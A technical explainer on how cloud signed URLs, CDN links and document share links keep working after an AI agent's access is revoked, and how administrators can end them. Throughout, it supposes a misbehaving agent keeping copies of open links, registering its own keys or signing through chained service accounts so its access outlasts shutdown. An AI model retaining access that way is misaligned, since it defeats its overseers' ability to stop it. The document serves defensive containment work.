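The first parameter to check in a leftover link is skoid. Every user delegation SAS has one, and it identifies whose permissions the link uses. If it is missing, someone signed the SAS with an account key. The ske parameter shows when the delegation key expires, whereas an Amazon presigned URL doesn't show when the session behind it ends.

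An agent with read-only access can sometimes create links that give other people access. A Microsoft training question about an AI agent that needs read-only access to a container lists the Storage Blob Data Reader role as one possible answer. According to the technical reference, that role lets the agent request a delegation key if the administrator assigns it at the storage account level or above. An agent with the role on only one container can't request a key unless it also has a role such as Storage Blob Delegator at the account level or above.

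When someone uses the link, Azure allows only operations that both the SAS and the identity's current roles permit. If an agent issues a link for reading and writing, and an administrator later limits the agent's role to reading, the recipient can still download the file but can't change it.

A user delegation SAS can't create, delete or list containers. A program that needs to do those things through a link has to use an account SAS, which is one reason an owner may have to leave shared-key access on.

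### Which expiry matters

The delegation key doesn't depend on the token the agent used to request it. Suppose an agent signs in at 09:00 on a Monday, receives a token that lasts an hour, and requests a seven-day key. The token expires at 10:00, but the key remains valid until 09:00 the following Monday. Links signed with the key keep working, and on Thursday the agent can sign more without contacting Entra again. Anyone who copies the key from the agent's memory or logs can also sign links.

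The key does limit how long the links last. Suppose an agent requests a seven-day key at noon on 1 June and immediately signs a SAS that expires at noon on 1 July. In the formula for signed links, *L* is 30 days away and *C*, the key's expiry, is seven days away. If nobody intervenes, the link ends after

min(30, 7) = 7 days,

at noon on 8 June, even though the URL still gives July as its expiry. If the agent signs the same SAS at noon on 5 June with the same key, the link works for only three days.

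Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob*, a guide to Azure's command-line tool, confirms that the SAS is valid for only seven days, even if its expiry is set later. The tool requests the delegation key automatically, with the same start and expiry as the SAS, so a user may not realise there is a separate key. Requesting another key doesn't extend an existing link, so the agent would have to sign a new link and send it to the recipient. By contrast, a 30-day SAS signed with the account key would last the full 30 days unless someone ended it.

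### Revoking a user delegation SAS

According to Microsoft's technical reference, an administrator can end a user delegation SAS early either by revoking the delegation keys or by changing the roles of the identity that requested the key.

Microsoft calls revoking the delegation keys the quickest method. The operation seems to apply to the whole storage account, because Microsoft's code samples specify the account but no user or individual key. If so, it also ends links that other people and programs signed with their own keys. They can request new keys, but they must reissue their links. The agent can also request a new key if it still has its role and can sign in, so the administrator needs to remove that access too.

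Changing the agent's roles affects only links that depend on the agent's identity. Azure checks the roles each time someone uses one of these links, so the administrator doesn't need to find them. However, the identity may get its permissions from several places, such as a group or a role on the whole subscription, and the administrator has to remove the permissions from all of them.

Restoring the roles can make the links work again. Sivakumaran lists this as a known risk but doesn't describe a test of it. Suppose an agent signs a five-day link on Monday morning, an administrator removes the agent's role that afternoon, and a colleague restores it on Wednesday after fixing the fault. The link would then work again until Saturday. Revoking the delegation keys before restoring the role prevents this.

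Both methods can take effect late because Azure Storage caches the delegation keys and role assignments. Microsoft's reference doesn't specify how long the delay can be. A link that still works just after revocation may stop working later without further action.

### Disabling or deleting the agent's account

If an administrator disables the agent's Entra account, links signed with an account key continue to work. Microsoft's documentation is unclear about whether user delegation links do too.

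The training course says that an administrator ends such a link by "revoking the Microsoft Entra ID credentials used to create the delegation key", which suggests that disabling the account would be enough. The technical reference lists only revoking the delegation key and changing the roles as ways to end the link. It says that Azure authorizes requests "with the Microsoft Entra credentials that were used to create the SAS", but the check it describes is whether the identity has the required permissions.

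If Azure checks only the account's roles and not whether the account is active, an agent's links could keep working after an administrator disables its account, until the delegation key expires up to seven days after its start time. The same could happen if an administrator deletes the account but its role assignments remain. Sivakumaran's tests don't cover either case, and no published test appears to settle the question.

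Disabling the account may only stop the agent from signing in again, so the administrator should also remove its roles and revoke the delegation keys. Deleting the account first could make the roles harder to remove, because the administrator may need the account's ID to find the role assignments.

### Deleted files that share a name with new ones

Deleting the file or container a link points to also stops the link, but the link may work again if someone reuses the name. Sivakumaran calls this problem "Use-after-Recreate". To see what Azure signs, Sivakumaran sent a request with a wrong signature. The error message included the string Azure had used to compute the correct signature. That string identified the file by the names of its storage account, container and blob, with no unique ID to distinguish it from a later file with the same name.

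Sivakumaran then tested what happens when someone deletes something and creates a replacement with the same name:

| What Sivakumaran replaced | Result for old links |
|---|---|
| A container | Links to the container worked on the new one |
| A blob | Links to the blob and to its container worked on the new blob |
| A whole storage account | No old links worked |

Replacing a storage account ended all three kinds of SAS. The account and service links stopped working because Azure gives every new account new keys. For user delegation links, Sivakumaran thinks Azure may revoke the delegation keys when someone deletes the account. The tests covered Blob Storage, but Sivakumaran expects tables and file shares to behave the same because Azure computes their signatures similarly.

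This could easily undo an owner's response to a misbehaving agent. Suppose an agent used an account key to sign a 30-day link to a container called weekly-report, and the owner deletes the container after finding the link. The following Monday, a scheduled program recreates the container and puts the new report in it. Anyone with the old link can now access the new report.

Sivakumaran's report also describes how an attacker could exploit this. Suppose a photo service gives each customer a container named after them, such as rsmith for Robert Smith, and a long-lived link to it. An attacker registers under many common names, saves the links and cancels the registrations. When a real Robert Smith joins, the attacker's old link opens his container.

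WithSecure reported the problem to Microsoft, which closed the case because it didn't meet the bar for a security fix, but passed the report to the relevant teams. Sivakumaran proposed that Azure give each container a unique ID and use it in the signature instead of the container's name. Microsoft's technical reference still defines the string to sign using names, so the problem presumably remains. Amazon's signatures also cover a file's path, and Sivakumaran suggested testing presigned URLs for the same weakness.

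### Newer storage types and links for one person

User delegation links used to work only for blobs and for Data Lake Storage, Azure's storage for large-scale data analysis. For other services, an agent had to use the account key to issue a SAS. *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (ellievail, 2026), a post on Microsoft's storage blog from January 2026, updated in April, announces general availability for those three services in all regions. An agent can now sign a link to something as small as a single queue message or table entry. Nobody has to turn on a setting in the storage account first, so an agent with the right roles may already be able to do this. Some of Microsoft's older pages still describe user delegation as limited to blobs.

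The signer can also limit a user delegation SAS to blobs whose names start with a given prefix. An agent that keeps each supplier's files under a separate prefix can share one supplier's files without exposing the whole container.

In February 2026, Microsoft released a preview of user-bound SAS, which works only for a named person or program. The signer puts the recipient's Entra ID in the SAS, and the recipient has to sign in to use it (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). The link is no longer a bearer capability, so someone who finds a copy in a log can't use it without signing in as the recipient. If the recipient belongs to another organisation, the owner of the storage account has to turn on allowCrossTenantDelegationSas. A supplier without an Entra identity can't use such a link.

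An older parameter, suoid, can also put a user's ID in a SAS, but Azure uses that ID to check the user's file permissions on storage accounts that organise files in true directories. A link that contains suoid is therefore not necessarily user-bound.

The February post, last updated in March, describes user-bound SAS as a preview, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced general availability since. But its guide for Azure's separate cloud in China, *Create a user delegation SAS for Azure Blob, Azure Files*, recommends the feature without calling it a preview. Binding a link to a recipient is optional, so an agent that can create user-bound links may still create ordinary ones that work for anyone.

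## Google Cloud signed URLs and links signed for content delivery networks

Google Cloud Storage's signed URLs look much like Amazon S3's presigned URLs. However, an agent on Google Cloud often signs them using an account other than its own. Disabling the agent's account then stops it from making new URLs, but existing ones keep working because they depend on the other account.

Google Cloud's *Signed URLs* gives an example URL for reading cat.jpeg in the bucket example-bucket, valid for 900 seconds from 18:13:09 UTC on 26 October 2018. The parameters work like Amazon's but start with "X-Goog-" instead of "X-Amz-", and the maximum lifetime is again seven days. X-Goog-Credential begins with the email address of a service account. Anyone who presents the URL uses that account's permissions for one request, which may read, write or delete an object.

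An agent can sign in three ways:

| How the agent signs | Whose identity the URL carries | Longest stated life |
|---|---|---|
| With a private key that someone downloaded for a service account | The service account | 7 days |
| By asking Google to sign for a service account with a key that Google manages | The service account | 12 hours in Google's command-line tool, 7 days otherwise |
| With an HMAC key | The service account or user that the key belongs to | 7 days |

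The first two methods use RSA, in which a private key makes the signature and a matching public key checks it. The third uses HMAC, the same kind of keyed hash Amazon uses, in which one secret both makes and checks the signature. Google Cloud also accepts Amazon's parameter names on URLs signed with HMAC keys, which helps people move programs from S3. A leftover URL containing X-Amz-Credential may therefore belong to Google, and the host name shows which company's rules apply.

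### Downloaded service-account keys

A service account can have several key pairs. If the customer manages a pair, they keep the private key and Google keeps only the public one. An agent with the private key can sign URLs locally without contacting Google. Google discourages this because someone has to create and download the key.

Google documents that a signed URL works until it expires or someone rotates the key used to sign it. Adding a new key does not disable the old one. Google Cloud describes rotation as creating a new key, moving every application to it, disabling the old key while watching for faults, and then deleting it. URLs signed with the old key should fail when the administrator disables it. After an incident, the administrator should disable the key first and then repair the other programs that relied on it.

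Google Cloud's *Method* entry for deleting keys warns that deleting a key does not revoke short-lived credentials obtained with it. If an agent exchanged its key for an access token before the deletion, and the service account has permission to sign for itself, the agent could use that token to have Google sign new URLs. Those URLs wouldn't depend on the deleted key.

The URL names the service account but not the key that signed it, so an administrator can't tell from its parameters whether the agent used a downloaded key or a Google-managed one. Checking the signature against each public key Google publishes for the account should identify the right one, provided Google still publishes it. The published keys may include one from a key pair that the agent generated itself. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* entry on service-account keys lists an operation for uploading a public key, so an agent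 with permission to use it doesn't need to download a key.

Google starts accepting a signed URL 15 minutes before the start time in X-Goog-Date. This suggests that an agent can give a URL a future start time, as it can on Amazon.

### Borrowing a service account's signature

An agent without a private key can use a Google operation called signBlob, which signs a piece of data on behalf of a service account. The process has four steps:

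1. The agent obtains an access token for its own identity.
2. It writes a string to sign, which contains the algorithm, the start time, the date and region, and a hash of the request it wants to authorize.
3. It sends the string to signBlob and names a service account. Google checks that the agent's identity has the permission iam.serviceAccounts.signBlob on that account, then signs with a private key that it never reveals.
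4. The agent adds the signature to the URL.

Google Cloud requires the caller to have permission to sign and the service account to have permission to perform the request, such as reading the object. Brainstacks' *Why GCS Signed URLs Become Complex with Workload Identity*, an article on a personal technical blog, is more explicit about timing. It says Google checks the caller's permission to sign when the caller requests the signature, and Cloud Storage applies the service account's permissions when someone uses the URL. This is consistent with Google's explanation that Cloud Storage processes a signed request with the authority of the account named in it. The URL does not identify the caller who requested the signature.

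Suppose an agent runs as the service account agent-7 and can sign for another account, reports-signer, which has access to a bucket of reports. At 09:00 on a Monday, the agent has Google sign a seven-day URL in the name of reports-signer. An administrator disables agent-7 at 10:00. The agent can no longer sign, but the URL keeps working because nobody has changed reports-signer. The URL also keeps working if the administrator leaves agent-7 active and only removes its permission to sign.

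In the formula for signed links, *L* is 09:00 the following Monday and *P* is when reports-signer loses access to the bucket. *K* is when the service stops accepting the key, which depends on when Google replaces it. Google Cloud's *Method* entry for signBlob says the key stays valid for at least 12 hours after signing, so this URL should work until at least 21:00 on Monday. Google Cloud's *Create signatures* warns that a signature with a longer stated life may stop working early because of key rotation. It gives no latest time, so the URL could fail on Monday night or last the full week.

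Google's command-line tool avoids this uncertainty by rejecting durations over 12 hours when it signs with a Google-managed key. The default is one hour, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud storage sign-url*. The 12-hour limit applies only to the tool. A program that calls signBlob directly can set a longer duration, so URLs that an agent signed with a Google-managed key may last longer than 12 hours.

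Elsewhere, Google gives a shorter figure of at least six hours for how long it keeps publishing a managed public key after last signing with it. The 12-hour figure is probably the better guide because it is specific to signBlob and appears in three places. Both figures are minimums, so they help someone who needs a URL to keep working but don't establish when it will stop. The only firm maximum is the URL's own expiry.

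The customer can't speed up the rotation by deleting the key, because customers control only the keys they manage themselves. To disable the URL early, the administrator has to change reports-signer or the object.

Stopping new signatures can also take more than one change, because a signBlob request can list a chain of service accounts, each with permission to act for the next. If agent-7 can act for a second account that can act for reports-signer, removing agent-7's direct permission on reports-signer doesn't stop it from signing through the second account.

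### HMAC keys

An HMAC key consists of an access ID, which appears in the URL, and a secret, which the agent uses to sign URLs locally. According to Google Cloud's *HMAC keys*, the access ID has 61 characters if the key belongs to a service account and 24 if it belongs to a user. An administrator who finds a leftover URL can therefore tell from the length of its access ID which kind of account to investigate.

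Google Cloud's *Manage HMAC keys for service accounts* explains how an administrator can list these keys and switch each one on or off. Deleting a key invalidates it immediately and permanently. If a key is only switched off, someone can switch it back on, and unexpired URLs signed with it will presumably work again.

Keys that belong to users are much harder to control. In *The Unauditable, Unmanageable HMAC Keys in Google Cloud*, Traxler (2024) reported that administrators couldn't list these keys or revoke another user's, and that Google's audit logs didn't record anyone creating or deleting them. Anyone with permission to view a project could create a key in the web console, so an agent using a browser under an employee's login could probably have created one without leaving an entry in those logs. Traxler, a researcher at the security company Vectra AI, reported this to Google in February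 2024. Google closed the report in June as "INTENDED_BEHAVIOR", without a fix.

According to Traxler, changing the user's password doesn't stop requests signed with the key, but suspending or deleting the user or removing the user's roles does. If someone later reactivates the user or restores the roles, signatures that haven't expired work again. Sivakumaran warned about the same problem on Azure, but here it is harder to deal with because the administrator can't find the key and delete it before restoring access.

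Traxler's demonstration puts the signature in a request header, and the article gives seven days as the lifetime of such signatures. Google's documentation gives seven days for signed URLs, but signed headers are valid only within 15 minutes of their start time. Despite this disagreement about headers, Traxler's findings about suspension and roles should also apply to URLs, because both kinds of signature depend on the same key and account.

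Traxler also asked Google for a policy to stop users from creating these keys. Google's HMAC documentation now describes the restrictAuthTypes constraint, which restricts requests signed with HMAC keys and stops people from creating or activating them for a chosen type of account. This seems to be the control Traxler asked for, although it covers every user key on the resource and doesn't show which ones exist. Google Cloud also publishes a version of the page that doesn't mention user keys, so it's unclear whether Google still offers them everywhere.

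### Comparing the ways to end a URL

| What the administrator does | Effect on URLs already signed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the agent's permission to sign for a service account | None | Inferred from Google's description of signing; Brainstacks places this check at signing |
| Deletes a downloaded key | Ends every URL signed with it | Documented |
| Deletes an HMAC key | Ends every URL signed with it | Documented |
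| Disables the service account | Probably ends all URLs in its name | Inferred |
| Removes the service account's access to the bucket | Ends its URLs for that bucket | Google documents that the account needs permission; the check at each use is inferred, and Traxler reports the same effect for users |
| Renames the object | The old URL finds nothing | Inferred, because the signature covers the object's path |

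There is only indirect evidence that disabling a service account invalidates its signatures. Google Cloud advises customers to disable an account and confirm that their traffic is unaffected before deleting it, because deletion also removes the account's HMAC keys. This advice would make little sense if a disabled account's HMAC signatures still worked. It doesn't show that RSA signatures stop working too, though it would be surprising if Cloud Storage treated them differently. After an account is deleted, its HMAC keys can keep working for up to five minutes, and undeleting the account makes them usable again.

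When other programs depend on the service account, removing the account's access to the bucket is usually the best first step, because those programs keep their access to other buckets. As on Azure, the administrator has to remove every role that grants the access. This also disables URLs that other programs signed for the same bucket in the account's name. If the agent has its own HMAC key, deleting that key affects nobody else.

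Renaming an object breaks only the signed URLs for that object. Uploading a new file under the old name would probably make those URLs work again, as it did in Sivakumaran's Azure tests, because Google's signed string doesn't seem to include anything that distinguishes the new file from the old one.

### Upload forms and resumable uploads

An agent can also sign a web form that lets people upload files. The signature covers a policy document, which sets when the form expires and what kinds of file it accepts. Google's example lets anyone with the form add JPEG images of up to 1 MB to a bucket called travel-maps, under any name. The example is dated 2 November 2019 and expires on 16 June 2020, more than seven months later. If it is realistic, the seven-day limit on signed URLs doesn't apply to forms. A form signed with a Google-managed key could still stop working sooner if the key is rotated.

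Google Cloud's *Resumable uploads* describes how a program can send a large file in several requests and continue after a lost connection. The first request carries an access token or a signature, and Cloud Storage responds with an address called a session URI. Like a signed URL, the session URI is itself a credential, so anyone who obtains it can upload data without signing anything. It arrives in a response header, so a tool log that records headers will contain it.

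An upload session lasts up to a week, so it can continue after the signed URL that started it expires. If an agent signs a URL for seven days and the recipient starts a session in the last minute, the recipient can finish the upload almost 14 days after the agent signed. Even with a ten-minute URL, the recipient can have up to seven days and ten minutes.

The bucket shows no new object until the upload finishes, when it replaces any existing object of the same name. An administrator could revoke an agent's credentials on Monday, find nothing wrong in the bucket, and then have a file overwritten on Friday through a session the agent opened before it lost access.

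It is unclear whether revoking the signer's access ends an open upload session. Deleting the signing key probably doesn't, because later requests carry no signature for Cloud Storage to check. Removing the service account's permission would help only if Cloud Storage rechecks that permission during the upload. An owner who knows a session's address can cancel the session at any time by sending a DELETE request to that address. Otherwise, it is safest to assume that the session stays open for a week after the last moment someone could have started it.

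### Links signed for content delivery networks

A content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of files on servers in many places so that people can fetch them from nearby. Amazon's is CloudFront and Google's is Cloud CDN. Both can require signed links, which they check themselves using keys that the owner registers with the network.

Cloud CDN signs URLs with a 128-bit secret key. The owner attaches the key to a backend bucket, which connects the CDN to a storage bucket, or to a backend service, which connects the CDN to other servers. According to Google Cloud's *gcloud compute backend-buckets delete-signed-url-key*, the signer hashes and signs the full URL and chooses when it expires. The link's KeyName parameter contains the key's name.

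CloudFront uses a public and private key pair for signed links. The owner uploads the public key, adds it to a key group, and attaches the group to the files that need signed links. The signing program keeps the private key, and each link includes the public key's ID in the Key-Pair-Id parameter. If the signer puts a wildcard in the link's policy, one signature can cover a whole folder, and renaming a single file inside that folder does little to block access.

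When either network needs a file, it fetches it from storage under its own identity. The agent's account and its bucket permissions play no part. An administrator can delete the agent's Amazon user, end its role sessions and deny its role access to the bucket, and a CloudFront link that the agent signed will still work. *C* and *P* are infinite, so the formula for signed links reduces to

T(CDN) = min(*L*, *K*).

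The seven-day limit on storage URLs doesn't apply either, so *L* can be years away. If the expiry is too far off to wait for, the owner has to remove the key, which ends every link signed with it, including those from other programs. KeyName or Key-Pair-Id shows which key to remove. On CloudFront, the administrator should take the public key out of the key group but keep the requirement for signed links, because without it anyone could fetch the files.

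Deleting the file from storage is less reliable, because the network may have a cached copy and can keep serving it until the copy expires. The owner can clear cached copies from the network, which is called invalidation. But if the file is still in storage, the network will fetch it again the next time someone uses a valid link. Removing the key blocks a link even while a copy remains in the cache, because the network checks the signature before serving the copy.

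### Replacing a content-delivery key

Routine rotation keeps legitimate links working by running two keys side by side for a time:

1. Create a new key and register it with the network while the old one is still active. Cloud CDN allows up to three keys on each backend.
2. Move every program that signs links to the new key.
3. Wait until the last link signed with the old key has expired.
4. Remove the old key.

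If a program signed its last link with the old key on 1 March and set it to expire after 30 days, the owner can remove that key on 31 March without breaking anything.

This order is wrong after an agent has misbehaved, because the agent's links remain valid until the fourth step and anyone who copied the key can sign more until then. The owner should skip the wait and remove the old key as soon as the important programs have switched to the new one, or before they switch if the files are sensitive. Legitimate recipients will then need new links. The owner also has to keep the new key away from the agent and remove any permission it has to register keys, or it can add its own.

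## Document share links: the record belongs to the file

A document share link is a recorded link, stored as an entry on the file. The agent needs a credential to create that entry, but the service doesn't check the credential again when someone opens the link.

### What the service stores

Google Drive calls these entries permissions. According to Google, every file and folder has its own set. Each permission has a type, which specifies who gets access, and a role, which specifies what they can do. Suppose an agent creates a budget, shares it with a colleague for editing, and then opens it to anyone with the link. The file now has three permissions:

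| Type | Role | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| user | owner | The account that created the file |
| user | writer | The colleague |
| anyone | reader | Anyone who has the link |

The last row, the share link, doesn't identify the agent or the token the agent used. Google marks a permission when its associated account no longer exists, but only for users and groups, so an open link doesn't show whether its creator's account still exists.

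Files and folders also inherit permissions from the folder above them. If an agent shares a folder with anyone who has the link, it shares everything inside, including files that people add later. An employee could put a contract in that folder months after the company shut the agent down, and anyone with the old link could read it.

Dropbox used to tie each link to the person who created it, so one file could have several links with different settings. Since the start of 2024, Dropbox has tied new links to the content instead, and each file or folder can have at most one view link and one edit link. Dropbox then moved older links to the same system, finishing in December 2024 according to the University of Michigan's support page *Dropbox*. If two old links to a file had different settings, Dropbox kept the most restrictive settings.

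This makes it impossible to follow Tennison's advice to give each recipient a separate link. If an employee sends a customer the view link to a price list, and an agent later sends a supplier the view link to the same list, both recipients have the same link. Deleting the link to revoke the supplier's access also cuts off the customer. Passwords and expiry dates also apply to everyone who uses the link, so an agent that removes the password for one recipient removes it for all.

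### Open and restricted links

Share links have three scopes, which Google Drive sets through permission types. An open link (type "anyone") works for anyone who has it. An organisation link ("domain") works for anyone who signs in with an account from the organisation, and a named link ("user" or "group") works only for particular people or groups. Dropbox has corresponding settings, and its links can also require a password.

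Only an open link is a bearer capability, meaning that anyone who has it can use it. If a recipient forwards an organisation link to a competitor, the competitor can't open it without an account in that organisation. All three kinds of link can still outlast the agent, because the service stores them with the file.

A link's scope also determines whether the agent can still open the file. If the agent kept a copy of an open link, it can download the file even after the company suspends its account and revokes all its tokens, as long as its process is running and can reach the internet. If the link allows editing, the agent may also be able to change the file. With an organisation or named link, it would need an account that still works.

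### What happens when the company acts against the agent

Many agents connect to document services through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a token, which the user or an administrator can revoke. An administrator can also suspend or delete the account, or transfer its files to someone else.

The table shows what happens to an open link if the agent's own account owns the file. "Documented" means the vendor describes the outcome. "Inferred" means the outcome follows from something else the vendor or its customers describe.

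| Event | Google Drive | OneDrive | Dropbox | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone revokes the OAuth token | Works (inferred) | Works (inferred) | Works (inferred) | Works (inferred) |
| An administrator suspends the account | Works (inferred) | Works (inferred) | Works (documented) | Probably stops by default (inferred) |
| An administrator deletes the account without transferring its files | Stops (documented) | Works until the retention period ends (inferred) | Works if the content remains shared (documented) | Stops if the administrator forces the deletion (inferred) |
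| An administrator transfers the files | Works (inferred) | Works if the new owner keeps the sharing permissions (inferred) | Works (documented) | Works after the transfer (inferred) |

Files in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for team sites, belong to the site and not to one user as in OneDrive, so links to them should keep working after any of these actions against the agent's account.

#### Revoking the token

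Revoking a token is a smaller step than suspending or deleting the account that issued it, so a link that survives those steps should also survive revocation. This supports the first row for Google Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox. The evidence for Box is weaker. Making a Box account inactive logs it out of third-party apps and freezes its content, but Box describes these as separate effects, which suggests that logging out an app doesn't freeze anything by itself.

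#### Suspending the account

According to Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*, people who already have access to a suspended user's documents can still view and edit them. Google doesn't specify whether this includes people with an open link, but it probably does, because the link is the same kind of entry. D93 Schools' *Google Drive Files*, a school district's help page, warns staff that people often use files from accounts the district suspended years earlier. Some other Google products work differently. Collaborators on a shared Google Keep note, for example, lose access when the owner's account is suspended.

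An organisation can set its own limit on how long a suspended account's share links keep working. According to Stanford University's *How to Retain Google Drive Files After Collaborators Leave the University*, files owned by a suspended account disappear from Google Drive after 180 days and links to them stop working. The university still has the files at that point.

Dropbox states that shared links keep working during a suspension. Box, by default, prevents collaborators from opening an inactive user's content. Box's *Introducing a new feature to keep inactive user content available for collaborators* describes a checkbox that lets an administrator restore collaborators' access. An administrator might tick it so that colleagues can keep working, without considering who else the agent shared files with. Box promises the feature only for existing collaborators, so its effect on open links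 is unclear.

#### Deleting the account

Google keeps a deleted user's own Drive files for 20 days, but according to Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization*, nobody can open them unless an administrator restores the user. Restoring the user within that time would probably make the links work again. Files in shared drives belong to the organisation, so deleting the user doesn't affect them.

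OneDrive files remain available for longer. An administrator can set a retention period of 30 to 3,650 days, according to Microsoft's *Set the OneDrive retention for deleted users*. The OneDrive then goes into a recycle bin for 93 days. Microsoft says users can't access its shared content during that time, which implies that they can until then. Orchestry, which sells software for managing Microsoft's workplace services, says explicitly that open links keep working after an administrator deletes the account, and gives 30 days as the default retention period.

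If an administrator deletes an agent's account on 1 March and the retention period is 30 days, the agent's OneDrive links should work until 31 March, and the company could restore the files until 2 July. With the maximum retention setting, the links could work for almost ten years. Microsoft emails the deleted user's manager, or a secondary owner, before the retention period ends. An agent's account may have neither, in which case nobody would get the email.

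Dropbox's help pages conflict on whether a deleted team member's links keep working. According to *Admins*, Dropbox's guide to deleting team members, view and edit links the member created to team content stay active. On another page, Dropbox tells people leaving a team that their links no longer work. That page probably describes the links Dropbox replaced in 2024, because Dropbox listed as a benefit of the new system that links keep working after a member leaves. If nobody transfers the member's own files, links to them should stop working when Dropbox can no longer recover the files, which for most teams is after 180 days.

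Box does not delete an account that still has content unless the deletion is forced. Forcing it also deletes all the content, which should end every link to the account's files.

Some ways of removing an account leave it in control of its files. Dropbox can convert a team member's account to a personal one, which keeps eligible personal files. If an organisation signed up with Google by verifying an email address instead of a web domain, a removed user's account becomes a personal Google Account and keeps any files that nobody transferred. The organisation can no longer manage those files, so it can't remove the agent's links to them.

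#### Transferring the files

Companies transfer files to avoid losing them, and the transfer often preserves the links. Dropbox's *How to transfer a deleted team member's files* lists "shared links created by the former team member" among the items that move. Microsoft's *Simplified file transfer for departing employees* describes a "Move and keep sharing" option that preserves existing sharing permissions. These probably include open links.

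In Google Drive, ownership is a permission. Google's *Transfer file ownership* describes giving another user the owner role, which doesn't require changing the file's other permissions. When a Google administrator transfers files while deleting a user, files that the user hasn't shared with anyone are included only if the administrator chooses to include them. The default transfer therefore preserves the files most likely to have links.

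If an agent itself transfers ownership of a Google Drive file, its account usually remains an editor until the new owner removes it, according to Google. The new owner should remove its editor access as well as check the links, because the agent could edit the file again if someone reactivated its account.

In *Archiving and removing collaborators access*, cmoses2 (2026), a company's Box administrator, reported that people could still open a departed user's data after the company transferred it to another account, and asked how to remove that access. Box warns that shared content may be inaccessible during a transfer, which can take a long time. A link that fails during the transfer may work again afterward.

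### Whose file is it?

The table assumes that the agent has its own account and owns the files, but an agent may also work through an employee's account. Suppose Maria connects an agent to her Google account, and the agent opens one of her files to anyone with the link. Her company later finds a fault in the agent, revokes its token and deletes the software. The link still works because it belongs to Maria's file, and the company has taken no action against her account.

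Suspending Maria's account would probably leave the link working, and deleting the account would end the link only by removing her files. To end the link without deleting her files, someone has to find the permission and remove it, and it looks the same as one Maria created herself.

Giving the agent its own account helps, but only with files the account owns. Suppose the agent has opened three files to anyone with the link, and an administrator then deletes its account without transferring anything:

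| File | Owner | Link after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting notes that the agent wrote in its own Drive | The agent's account | Stops |
| A proposal that Maria shared with the agent for editing | Maria | Works |
| Drawings in a shared drive | The company | Works |

The agent created all three links under the same identity, but the deletion ends only the first. Deleting the agent's account also ends any link an employee created to a file the account owns.

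### Deleting the links

To close one link in Google Drive, a person with permission to share the file can open the sharing dialog and change the general access from "Anyone with the link" to "Restricted". A program can do the same in three steps:

1. Ask for the file's permissions with the operation permissions.list, which returns an ID for each one.
2. Find any permission of type "anyone", or of type "domain" if the agent opened the file to the whole organisation.
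3. Delete that permission by its ID.

If the file inherits the permission from a folder, the administrator should remove the permission at the folder, which also closes the link for everything else that inherits it. Named recipients have separate permissions, which remain after the open link is removed. If the agent invited a supplier by email address and also sent an open link, the administrator has to remove both the supplier's permission and the link.

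The University of Michigan warns that collaborators may still be able to find and use a shared Dropbox folder after a user removes it from their own view. It recommends unsharing the folder through its sharing dialog before removing it.

If there are many links, sharing logs can help the administrator list the files, and a program can then repeat the three Google steps for each one. A program can also close links file by file on the other services. If the agent kept its shared files in one folder and shared only the folder, one change may be enough. It's best to remove the links before transferring the files, because afterwards the agent's files are mixed with the new owner's.

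#### Copies and old addresses

Deleting a link doesn't remove any copies that recipients have downloaded or saved to their own accounts, where they control who can open them. When an administrator deletes a Dropbox team member, Dropbox can remove the files from that member's devices the next time they connect, but this doesn't remove files that outsiders downloaded through a link.

A disabled link can also start working again. The address of a Google Drive file contains the file's ID, which stays the same when the sharing settings change. Suppose an agent sends out an open link in February, an administrator restricts the file in March, and in June a colleague turns link sharing back on so that a new customer can read it. The February link now works again for everyone who kept it. To avoid this, the colleague can share a copy of the file, which has a new ID.

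This resembles the problem Sivakumaran found on Azure, where an old link worked on a new file with the same name. By contrast, a Google Drive link can reopen the original file under new sharing settings, but it doesn't open a new file with the old name. Dropbox links also seem to stop working when someone deletes a file and adds another with the same name.

### Turning off external sharing

An administrator who can't find every link can forbid sharing outside the organisation. According to Google's *Manage external sharing for your organization*, this blocks new links to outsiders and ends their access to anything shared with them earlier. In the formula for recorded links, the ban gives every external link the same *G*, the moment a policy forbids it, even if nobody has found the link. It doesn't stop colleagues from using links within the organisation.

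The change can take up to 24 hours. Google warns that it may enforce the old and new settings intermittently during that time, so a link that fails at 3 p.m. may work at 4 p.m. If a file is sensitive, the administrator should remove its link directly instead of waiting.

Turning off external sharing for a whole company would also break its employees' legitimate links. Google lets an administrator apply the setting to one organisational unit, a set of accounts that is often one department's. A company can put an agent's account in its own unit and turn off external sharing there. The administrator should also check the account's groups, because a group's setting overrides the unit's. Files in shared drives need a separate check, because a shared drive can belong to a different unit. If the agent works through an employee's account, the setting affects all of that employee's external sharing.

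Removing the Google Drive service from an account has a similar effect. Google then allows only people inside the organisation to use the files that the account owns, even if the sharing settings allow outsiders. Adding an Archived User licence, which companies buy to keep a former employee's data, removes that restriction. An administrator who adds one to preserve an agent's files could reopen the external links to them.

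Old links may also start working again when someone turns external sharing back on. Google doesn't specify whether they do, but turning sharing off blocks access without necessarily deleting the permissions on each file. The administrator should therefore treat the block as temporary and remove the agent's links while it's in force. Other services may apply a similar setting only to new links, so an administrator should test an existing link from outside the organisation before relying on the setting in OneDrive, Dropbox or Box.

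### How strangers find unlisted links

People often treat an open link as private because they have sent it to only a few recipients. Georgiev and Shmatikov (2016), in *Gone in Six Characters*, showed that strangers could find such links by guessing. OneDrive then had a button that turned a long share link into a short one, using a service run by the link-shortening company Bitly. The short link ended in a token of letters and digits, many of them six characters long. With 62 possible characters, there were

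62⁶ ≈ 57 billion

possible tokens, equivalent to about 36 bits of randomness. Tennison's recommended minimum is 120.

Georgiev and Shmatikov generated 100 million six-character Bitly tokens at random and looked them up from 189 machines. About 42 per cent led to a web address. They did the same for seven-character tokens, which were no harder to guess because they almost always began with 1. Of those, 29 per cent led to a web address. They estimated that looking up every possible Bitly link on rented Amazon machines would cost about $36,700.

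A minority of these links, 24,199, led to live OneDrive pages. The long addresses behind them contained an account ID and often a key that granted access. The researchers put these into the address of the account's top folder and could then see other files shared under the same key, including files that had no short link. They found more than 1.3 million publicly accessible files this way. About 7 per cent of the accounts had a folder that anyone could write to. OneDrive automatically copies changed files to its users' computers, so an attacker could have used these folders to spread malware.

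The researchers recorded file and folder names but didn't open the files, so the study doesn't show how many were sensitive or how many their owners had meant to publish. They also found no evidence of attackers using the method.

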